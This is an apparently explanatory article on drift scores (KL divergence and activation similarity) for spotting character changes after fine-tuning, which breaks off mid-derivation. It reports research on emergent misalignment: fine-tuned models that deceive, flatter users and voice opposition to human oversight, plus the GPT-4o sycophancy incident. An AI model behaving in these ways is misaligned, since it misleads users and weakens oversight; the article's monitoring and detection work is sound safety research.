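# General drift scores as a backstop to trait tests for fine-tuned language models

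## What trait tests cover and why a second check is wanted

Developers usually check a retrained language model by listing behaviours, such as flattery or deception, and testing for each one before and after training. This fixed list is called a trait panel. Even a long, careful panel can omit a trait that changed. A general drift score is a single number for how far a model has moved from an earlier version of itself. Anyone with access to both versions can compute it without first deciding which behaviours to look for. It could therefore serve as a backstop, because a change in an unlisted trait might still raise the score.

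### Fine-tuning and the reference model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets these weights by making the model predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional data, usually far less of it. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI builds ChatGPT's models by fine-tuning a pretrained model on ideal responses from people or existing models, then applying reinforcement learning. In that step, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely.

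Developers usually keep training a model after turning it into an assistant. OpenAI shipped five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new training, so a drift score needs a fixed starting point. That starting point, the reference model, is the model just before the fine-tuning under study, and it is usually already an assistant. A score measured from the raw pretrained model would also include the changes that made it an assistant, which could hide the effect of the latest fine-tuning.

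Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + BA

with a constant scaling factor on BA. The rank r is small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, whereas at rank 32 A and B together have 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. B starts at zero, so before the first training step the model is exactly the reference model. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

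After training, a developer can add BA into W₀ to get an ordinary model of the original size. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium datasets typical of fine-tuning, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the small matrices could hold. Even so, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, which matters for any score computed directly from the weights.

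The model turns input text into output probabilities by computing intermediate vectors, called activations, at each layer. Unlike the weights, the activations vary with the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations and outputs, so drift can be measured in any of the three.

### Character as a tendency

Character here means patterns of behaviour, with no claim about an inner life. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) defines stable tendencies as response patterns that remain consistent across generation settings, without implying an enduring personality. For developers, consistency across prompts mostly matters more. An assistant is sycophantic if it flatters most users on most topics, not if it flatters one user once. Leading labs deliberately shape such tendencies through what *Open Character Training* (2025) describes as character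 training, aiming for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

A stable tendency still varies with the situation. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), repeated personality measurements under neutral conditions gave nearly the same results, but the results changed when the test placed the model in a bar, a vehicle or a workplace. With AutoGen, a system for building AI agents, the conscientiousness score dropped by nearly 20 points in several locations. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) reasonably treats a trait as an average tendency over many situations, with some variation around it being normal. On this view, a model's character has changed if that average differs before and after fine-tuning, measured on the same varied set of prompts.

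### Narrow training, broad change

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in areas unrelated to the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Neither training on secure code nor training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching, had this effect.

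Harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. A developer who tested the insecure-code model only on coding would have seen the bad code but missed the harmful behaviour elsewhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features, one of which predicts whether a model will behave this way. At least some of these changes can therefore be detected in a model's activations.

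### EMERGE, a worked trait panel

Most later studies kept the original measure, one overall rate of misaligned answers to a small set of questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) replaced it with EMERGE, a November 2026 benchmark with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, roughly 400 for each. They used LoRA to fine-tune eight open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters, separately on each of thirteen datasets that induce emergent misalignment, which produced 104 fine-tuned models.

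Two further language models act as judges and score every answer from 0 to 100 against a rubric for the behaviour in question. Answers below 30 count as misaligned, and incoherent answers drop out. If r is the rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the remaining room for getting worse that the fine-tune used up. Zero means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The scaling can make a modest rise look large. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers to about 70% of the deception items before any fine-tuning, so an average rise of 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.425.

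A shift alone does not show that the harmful answers caused it, since training on car-repair questions might change a model whatever the answers were. Domingues and colleagues therefore also trained matched benign controls, which are models fine-tuned on the same prompts with the same settings but with harmless answers. These are the average shifts for the two groups.

| Behaviour | Typical test item | Harmful answers | Benign control |
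|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Question that invites a common misconception | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Sycophancy | User asserts a wrong answer | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Deception | Pressure to deny a known fact | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Dangerous content | Request for help with fraud or malware | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Anti-human sentiment | Statement against human oversight of AI | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive and toxic content | Request for insults or hateful remarks | 0.213 | −0.001 |
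| Discrimination | Ambiguous story that invites a stereotyped guess | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| CBRN risk | Question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |

Over all eight behaviours, the average is 0.233 for the harmful answers and −0.023 for the controls, so the content of the answers caused the damage. The controls closely match the harmful datasets in twelve of thirteen cases, but the secure-code control shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code dataset. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on that *secure* code, while no other control result exceeded 0.090. Some of the apparent effect of insecure code in that model may therefore come from training on any code, secure or not.

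EMERGE also removes test items on the same subject as the training data. For example, if a model was trained to write insecure code, its response to a request for malware gives little evidence about emergent misalignment, so EMERGE leaves that item out. It also excludes any behaviour with fewer than 100 items left for a given dataset. The filter usually removes few items, and the insecure code dataset keeps 98.4% of them. But the dataset that trains hallucination covers so many subjects that it keeps only 49.8%, and its overall score is based on five behaviours instead of eight.

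The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so part of its shift may be lost competence. LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen's 64 layers, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that it reached too little of the model's unusual architecture to have much effect.

### Traits that nobody listed

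EMERGE does not cover every form of misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues do not claim that it does; they built it so that others can add behaviours. A test can also miss a change in a behaviour it covers if its questions address the wrong aspect of that behaviour. For example, EMERGE has several sets of sycophancy questions. The average shift was 0.248 on questions that test whether a model tailors political answers to the user's stated affiliation, but only 0.005 on questions where the user challenges an answer and asks whether the model is sure. A panel with only the second set would have shown almost no change in sycophancy.

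On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. Its other behaviour tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their impression was a crude general check, and they correctly noticed a problem without naming a trait. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the better-defined measures looked good.

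A careful developer might think to test for sycophancy, but nobody would think to test for the trait described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the rise to a reward that favoured creature metaphors, used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in samples generated without the personality. No test detected the habit. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to count how often it appeared. The habit was harmless, but a harmful one could spread in the same way.

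### What one number leaves out

A single number has its own problem, and EMERGE provides good evidence on it. Domingues and colleagues compared their eight-behaviour profiles with the usual single rate, the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original insecure-code work. The single rate was a good measure of *how much* a model had changed, with a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. Behaviours tend to worsen together, and one shared axis accounts for 77.5% of the variation in the profiles.

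The single rate was a much worse guide to *what* had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, whereas resampling the test items typically gives a largest difference of only 0.07. Each model was trained only once, so chance in the training run may explain some of the gap. The insecure-code dataset scored 0.00 on the single rate, averaged over the eight models, despite a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A dataset of wrong mathematics also scored 0.00, despite a shift of 0.31 in deception.

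That single rate at least counts harmful answers, whereas a drift score measures change of any kind. A model that became terse and one that began to lie could therefore get the same score. The score can prompt an investigation, but someone still has to find out what changed.

### What a backstop has to do

A drift score is worth running beside a panel only if it rises when a trait outside the panel changes and stays low when no trait changes. The second requirement is harder to meet because all successful fine-tuning changes the model. Matched benign controls test for this. If the score is as high for the control as for the model trained on harmful answers, it is measuring the effect of training in general rather than the change of character.

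Suppose a developer has nine fine-tuned models and knows from thorough testing that four changed in character and five did not. The changed models have drift scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the unchanged ones have scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1. An alarm threshold of 0.5 misses one of the four changed models, a false negative rate of 25%, and flags one of the five unchanged models, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.18 catches all four changed models but also flags three of the five unchanged ones.

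Both rates depend on the alarm threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Here the changed model scores higher in 15 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

The candidates for the job fall into three families:

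- Output divergence compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token on the same text, usually by a measure called KL divergence.
- Activation dissimilarity compares the internal vectors that the two models compute while they process the same text.
- Weight distance measures the size of the difference between the two sets of weights, and needs no text at all.

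## KL divergence: how far the outputs moved

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures the difference between the reference model's and the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities as a single number. Of the three families of drift score, output divergence is closest to what users see. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that outputs are also simpler to compare than activations, because each position in the output has the same meaning in both models. Many output measures also need no access to a model's internals.

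### A single token

For two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

where the sum runs over every token t. The logarithm is positive when P makes the token more likely than Q does, and negative when P makes it less likely. Weighting by P(t) gives the average of that logarithm over tokens drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The total is never negative, equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, and has no upper limit.

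The order of P and Q matters. Forward KL puts the reference model first, KL(reference‖fine-tuned), and reverse KL puts the fine-tuned model first. Suppose a question allows only two tokens, "Yes" and "No". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then

forward: 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.3649 − 0.1386 = 0.226 nats

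reverse: 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.2433 + 0.5545 = 0.311 nats

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that reverse KL is large when the new model puts a lot of probability where the reference model put little, and forward KL is large when the new model puts little probability where the reference model put a lot. Suppose the reference model opens one answer in 10,000 with an insult, and the fine-tuned model opens one in 20 that way. Counting only insult or no insult, reverse KL is 0.262 nats and forward KL is 0.051. If fine-tuning instead makes an opening safety warning rarer, from one answer in 20 to one in 10,000, the two values swap. A developer who mainly fears new bad habits should therefore prefer reverse KL.

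Two related measures give the same value whichever model comes first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event. In the Yes/No example it is 0.3. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions. In the same example it is 0.063 nats. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) notes that Jensen–Shannon divergence always lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.693). KL is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P might produce.

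### Whole responses

Character shows in whole responses, so the useful quantity is the KL between the two models' distributions over complete answers to a prompt. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The KL for answers therefore splits into a sum of KLs for tokens:

KL(P‖Q) = average over answers y drawn from P of Σₙ KL( P(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

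Here x is the prompt and y₁…yₙ₋₁ are the answer's tokens before token n. The average must be taken over answers sampled from P, so reverse KL needs answers from the fine-tuned model and forward KL needs answers from the reference model.

Developers can't average over every possible answer, so they sample. Lambert describes the usual method for reverse KL. The fine-tuned model generates an answer, each model processes it in a single pass, and the developer records the log-probability each assigns to its tokens. The fine-tuned model's total minus the reference model's total estimates the KL. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL is never negative. In the Yes/No example, sampling "Yes" gives ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.405 and sampling "No" gives 1.386. The average over many samples is 0.311, but 60% of single samples are negative.

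Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by summing over the whole vocabulary at every position in the sampled answer, instead of using only the token that came up. The models have already computed the probabilities this requires. The new estimate has the same average as the standard one, is never negative and is never noisier. They tested it on GPT-2, a small older model, fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Both methods gave a reverse KL of 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. A popular alternative, which forces every estimate to be positive, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

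### Choosing the prompts and the text

The first step is to choose the prompts, because the score measures drift only on those prompts. A backstop should use a broad set that includes everyday questions, advice, arguments, refusals and long tasks. Some well-known KL measurements use a different kind of set. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), for example, used forward KL on prompts from the new task to predict lost abilities. A model retrained on tax questions will answer tax questions very differently, but that difference is little evidence of how it now treats a user who is upset.

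The developer must then decide who writes the text that both models score.

If the fine-tuned model writes the scored text, the text contains the model's new habits about as often as the model shows them. A rant that appears in 5% of answers appears in about 5% of the scored text, and the reference model assigns a low probability to each sentence of the rant. This method takes more compute because each new fine-tuned model must write its own answers, and it means that two fine-tuned models are scored on different text.

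If the reference model writes the text, the same batch of answers can be used to test every later fine-tune. Behaviour that fine-tuning removed is easy to detect, because the fine-tuned model gives low probability to text it no longer tends to write. But a rant that only the fine-tuned model produces never appears in these answers, and its only trace is a small drop in the probability of the ordinary openings it replaced.

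The third option is to measure KL on a fixed corpus. *Displacement Is Not Direction*, a 2026 paper on compressed language models, distinguishes KL measured on a corpus such as WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from KL measured only on response tokens. A fixed corpus gives a consistent measure because every model is scored on the same text. But encyclopedia articles have few points where an assistant would choose between agreeing and objecting, or between helping and refusing. Neither model generated the text, so the total is not the response-level KL in either direction, and the guarantee derived below doesn't cover it. A fixed set of assistant conversations would include more such choices, but the total still wouldn't be the response-level KL.

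Both models need the same system prompt, chat format and sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest tokens. Otherwise the score mixes the effect of training with the effect of the settings. If the deployed model will run at a low temperature, the developer should measure the divergence at that temperature, because the guarantee applies only to the distributions compared.

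The last choice is whether to report KL per token or per response. KL per token lets a developer compare short answers with long ones, but the guarantee requires KL per response. A mean of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token answer, which is a large change even though the per-token figure looks negligible. Per-token averages also dilute a change confined to a few decisive words, so they can understate targeted changes.

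### When an interface returns only the likeliest tokens

A developer with both sets of weights can compute the probability of every token, but someone using a commercial API may get only the top 20 or so at each position. Storage is another reason to keep only the most likely tokens. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) puts the full distribution at about 485 kilobytes per position, against 480 bytes for the top 60 tokens.

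*HALT* (2026) found that the top 20 tokens carry 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. The remaining few per cent matter more for detecting drift than in most applications, because a rare new habit starts among the tokens outside the top 20.

The size of the loss depends on what the developer does with the missing part. One method keeps only the reference model's top tokens and rescales both distributions so that each sums to 1. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) uses this method to train small probes of a model's internal layers, and warns that it does not simply approximate full KL with less compute. The method ignores all probability outside the top tokens. For example, suppose three tokens have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.48, 0.312 and 0.208. The third token becomes about 21 times as likely, but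 the first two keep their ratio, so a top-2 score is exactly zero, while the full reverse KL is 0.45 nats.

Rescaling each model's own list separately causes the opposite problem: if a token on the first model's list is absent from the second's, the second model appears to give it zero probability and the KL becomes infinite. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this because the midpoint is above zero wherever either model's probability is. Another remedy is to combine all the unlisted tokens into a single "other" outcome, which recovers the full 0.45 nats in the three-token example. Combining outcomes can never raise KL, so the result is a lower bound on the true value. A low result therefore doesn't rule out a large change, though a high one can still justify an alarm.

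The sampling recipe needs only one probability per position from each model, that of the token written, so the truncation doesn't affect it if the interface can score a given text. However, *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that the function most people would try first, which scores a whole sequence in one call in common serving software, gives biased values. In the same paper, identical queries sent to five models up to 64 times returned top-20 lists that varied. For most models, the combined lists from repeated queries contained 3% to 5% more than 20 tokens, and for one that routes each token through only part of its weights, about 10% more. Some apparent drift therefore comes from the serving system, and comparing the reference model with itself is an easy way to measure how much.

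### What a small KL guarantees

Unlike any trait panel result, a low KL per response limits the change in every behaviour at once, including behaviours that nobody thought to list.

Take one prompt and any yes/no property of an answer, such as whether it flatters the user. Let r be the rate at which the reference model's answers have the property, and r′ the rate for the fine-tuned model. Total variation is the largest gap in probability for any event, so |r′ − r| cannot exceed it. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits total variation in terms of KL:

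|r′ − r| ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

To get from one prompt to a whole prompt set, average both sides. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so

|change in overall rate| ≤ √(mean KL per response / 2)

Total variation is the same in both directions, so the limit holds for both forward and reverse KL. A developer who has both can use the smaller value.

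| Mean KL per response | Most that any behaviour's rate can change |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 1 percentage point |
| 0.02 nats | 10 percentage points |
| 0.08 nats | 20 percentage points |
| 0.5 nats | 50 percentage points |
| 2 nats or more | 100 percentage points (no limit) |

The same argument covers graded scores, such as a judge's rating rescaled from 0 to 1. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a version for any such score, averaged over prompts. Their limit is √(2 · KL), twice the one above, because their proof allows the score to change by twice the total variation, while a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the total variation itself. For scores with no maximum, such as those from many reward models, the limit depends on how often the reference model produces extreme scores, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*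 (2024) shows.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for common behaviours. At 0.02 nats of reverse KL, a behaviour that the reference model shows in 50% of answers really can rise to almost 60%. For rare behaviours, which are often the frightening ones, it is far too pessimistic. A better limit comes from an intermediate step, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses to prove results of this kind. Sort all possible answers into those that have the property and those that don't. Since lumping outcomes together never raises KL, the KL between the two yes/no rates can't exceed the KL between the full distributions:

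r′ · ln(r′/r) + (1 − r′) · ln( (1 − r′)/(1 − r) ) ≤ reverse KL

If the reference model threatens users in 0.1% of answers and the mean reverse KL is 0.02 nats, r′ can be at most about 1.2%. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser ceiling of 10.1%. Forward KL of the same size gives about 2.4%, which is another reason to prefer reverse KL when looking for new behaviour. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined form of Pinsker's inequality that provides most of this improvement without requiring an equation to be solved.

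Above 2 nats, the limit √(KL/2) exceeds 1. It then excludes nothing, because no rate can change by more than 100 percentage points. The standard Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit of √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is always below 1. This doesn't help much, because at 2 nats it still allows a change of 93 points.

Fine-tuned models can easily end up in this range. The GPT-2 film reviewer reached 6.76 nats, more than three times the level at which Pinsker's limit stops ruling anything out. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points over a 200-token answer requires a mean of no more than 0.0001 nats per token. A small correction to an existing assistant might achieve that, but a fine-tune that gives the model a new writing style almost certainly won't. KL also adds up over a conversation, so an AI agent that takes 100 steps at 0.02 nats each reaches 2 nats for the session. At that point, the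 limit no longer restricts how much fine-tuning could have changed the chance that the agent does something bad at least once.

The limit also applies only to the average over the prompts in the set. If the set has no medical questions, the score can be low however much the model's medical advice has changed. A low average also allows large changes on a few prompts within the set. For example, a mean of 0.02 nats over 1,000 prompts could come from ten prompts with 2 nats each and 990 with none, and the behaviour on those ten could change completely. The limit would still hold, because ten prompts in 1,000 can move the overall rate by only one percentage point.

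### Why a large KL proves nothing about character

By this inequality, KL must be large when behaviour changes a lot, but it can also be large when no trait has changed.

Suppose the reference model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and fine-tuning makes the model begin every answer that way while leaving the rest of each answer as it would have been after that opening. Reverse KL is then at least ln(100), or 4.6 nats. If another fine-tune raises the share of answers containing a lie from 0.1% to 10%, the reverse KL could be as low as 0.37 nats. The harmless verbal tic can therefore score about twelve times as high as the dishonesty. A real fine-tune that taught lying would probably change other things too and score above that minimum, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

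Any fine-tune that raises lying from 0.1% to 10% on the measured prompts must have a reverse KL of at least 0.37 nats, whatever method produced it. If the developer has accurately measured the full response-level KL and found 0.05 nats, that change did not happen on those prompts. A low score can therefore rule out a change like this in a trait that nobody tested. A high score only gives the developer a reason to read the answers and compare them with those of a matched benign control.

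Low KL also doesn't mean that the model's internals stayed the same. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models with similar outputs can have quite different activations. An internal difference that doesn't affect the outputs on one set of prompts may affect them on another.

### Which earlier model to measure from

Substituting the raw pretrained model for the reference model can give a badly misleading score, even though the pretrained model is often the one that developers publish and cite. Evidence from emergent misalignment suggests why this happens.

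In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (July 2025), Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the assistant built from it, and that assistant after Betley and colleagues' insecure-code training. Giordani ran each version on the same 400 examples from each of nine datasets and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the answers. A value closer to zero means the model gave the answer a higher probability. These are the averages for five of the datasets.

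| Text | Assistant | Pretrained model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that help with harmful requests (Toxic) | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |
| Openly hateful answers (Toxic QA) | −711.7 | −626.8 | −635.6 |
| Insecure code, the training data | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 |
| True answers to factual questions (TruthfulQA) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |
| Answers to ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 |

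On the first dataset, the misaligned model differs from the pretrained model by 6.5 nats and from the assistant by 70.7. Individual prompts show the same pattern. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant strongly favoured continuations such as "help", while the pretrained and misaligned models spread their probability over more continuations, including "control" and "erase". Giordani concludes that insecure-code training mostly wears away the earlier alignment training, so the older behaviour comes back.

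The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The misaligned model also resembles the pretrained one on harmless text, as the last two rows show, so the resemblance isn't specific to bad behaviour. The experiment has only one misaligned model. It also doesn't compute KL, and two models can give the same total probability to a text while giving different probabilities to the alternatives. The paper's figures for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, suggest that the misaligned and pretrained models do differ in this way. On all nine datasets, the misaligned model's average entropy is closer to the assistant's than to the pretrained model's.

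Later work also counts against the idea that misaligned models simply revert to their pretrained behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, scored pretrained and misaligned Qwen models on the same questions. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the harmlessness scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained model's, and their average correlation with its scores across questions was only 0.30. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, proposes instead that fine-tuning draws on a persona structure already present in the assistant.

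Whoever is right, KL should be measured from the assistant, because harmful fine-tuning can move some outputs back towards the pretrained model. For example, the pretrained model might decline 20% of dangerous requests, the assistant 95%, and the assistant after a bad fine-tune 25%. If we count only whether the model declines, the KL from the pretrained model is 1.34 nats for the assistant and 0.007 nats after the bad fine-tune. The score falls almost to zero even though the model has become much more dangerous. Measured from the assistant, the same fine-tune scores 1.70 nats.

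When updates are as frequent as GPT-4o's were, measuring each new model only against the latest version can understate the total drift. KL is not a true distance, so the KL between the first version and the last can exceed the sum of the KLs for each update. For example, five updates of about 0.02 nats each could raise a behaviour from 26% of answers to 74%. The updates sum to 0.1 nats, but the KL between the first version and the last would be 0.5. Total variation is a true distance, so five updates limited to 10 points each can add up to at most 50 points. A developer can get a much more informative figure by keeping one older release and scoring each new model against it as well.

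## Representation similarity: how far the activations moved

Measuring activation drift requires the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, so someone with only API access can't do it. But an activation score can detect a change that has not yet affected the model's answers to the prompts in the set.

It isn't obvious which differences between activations matter, so every activation score is designed to ignore some kinds of change. Fine-tuning can easily shift every activation by the same amount in the same direction, and several common scores don't detect this.

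### From prompts to two matrices

The developer runs the same N texts through both models, in the same chat format, and records the activations at one layer. A model computes one vector per token, so the developer keeps the last token's vector or averages over several tokens to get a single vector of D numbers for each text. D is often several thousand. Stacking these vectors as rows gives a matrix X for the reference model and a matrix Y for the fine-tuned model, where row i of both matrices comes from the same text.

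If the text is only a user's question, the score measures a change in how the model processes questions. Measuring the change partway through an answer requires text that includes an answer, and both models must process the same one. The source of that answer matters in the same way as for KL. Leaving out the first few tokens is also sensible. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that the vectors added by LoRA sometimes spike in size on these tokens, and a few huge vectors can dominate an average.

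Drift scores also depend on which layer is compared. Below the first layer that fine-tuning changed, both models compute identical activations from the same text, so every drift score is zero. Klabunde and colleagues note that comparing all layers gives the most detail, while using only the second-to-last layer saves effort. One pass through a model computes every layer, so a developer can record several with little extra work.

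### Four ways to compare the matrices

**Mean activation shift.** Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the two models' activations for text i. The score is the length of the average difference:

mean shift = ‖ (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ) ‖

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense because the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the reference model, so each position in the activation vector initially had the same role in both. Activations are much longer vectors at some layers than at others, so the developer should divide the result by the average length of the reference activations before comparing layers.

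The other three scores can also compare networks that were never copies of each other. Two such networks might store the same information along different directions, so subtracting one network's activations from the other's would be meaningless.

**Linear CKA.** *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed centred kernel alignment to find matching layers in networks with different starting weights or architectures. The developer first centres each matrix, which means subtracting each column's average over the texts. With X and Y now standing for the centred matrices,

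CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent way to compute it. For each model, make an N × N table of the dot products between every pair of centred activations, then treat the two tables as long vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them. CKA is 1 when the two models arrange the texts identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and the drift score is 1 − CKA.

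**Orthogonal Procrustes distance.** This method rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch:

d² = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) follow the standard practice of centring each matrix and scaling it to a Frobenius norm of 1, so the squared distance d² lies between 0 and 2.

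**Comparison of pairwise distances.** For each model, the developer computes the distance between the activations of every pair of texts, which gives N(N − 1)/2 distances for N texts. The drift score is 1 minus the correlation between the two models' lists of distances. Neuroscientists developed this method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare recordings of brain activity. With Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, only the order of the distances affects the score. The distance can be Euclidean (the length of the straight line between two points) or cosine (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and this choice affects what the score can detect.

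### A push that centring removes

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector v to the activation for every text, so that yᵢ = xᵢ + v. If v points in a direction that the model uses for flattery, the model becomes more flattering everywhere. A backstop should catch this kind of broad change in character.

The average activation moves by v as well, from x̄ to x̄ + v. Centring subtracts the average from each activation:

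yᵢ − ȳ = (xᵢ + v) − (x̄ + v) = xᵢ − x̄

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector v to the activations for every text, so that xᵢ becomes yᵢ = xᵢ + v. Centring removes v, so the centred matrices are identical. CKA is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is exactly 0, however long v is. Euclidean distances between texts also stay the same, because yᵢ − yⱼ = xᵢ − xⱼ. The mean shift, however, equals the length of v.

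The mean shift has the opposite weakness. If fine-tuning moves half the activations in one direction and the other half equally far in the opposite direction, the average difference is zero.

Four texts with two-dimensional activations illustrate both problems. The horizontal axis represents the text's subject and the vertical axis represents flattery. The reference activations are (1, 2), (3, 2), (5, 2) and (7, 2). The table shows how four changes to these activations affect each score. Procrustes is the squared distance after centring and scaling, and the last column is 1 minus the rank correlation of cosine distances.

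| Change to the four points | Mean shift | 1 − CKA | Procrustes | Cosine distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four move up by 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| The outer two move up by 2, the inner two down by 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| All four rotate by 90° about the origin | 6.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All coordinates double | 4.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the model becomes more flattering on every subject, and the two centred scores stay at zero. Cosine distances change because angles depend on where the origin is, but the cosine score is only 0.06 because the push swaps the order of one pair of distances. In the second row, the model becomes more flattering on two subjects and less on the other two, and the mean shift is zero.

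The developer can close both gaps with numbers already in hand. Write δᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ for the change on text i and δ̄ for the average change. Then

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ ‖δᵢ − δ̄‖²

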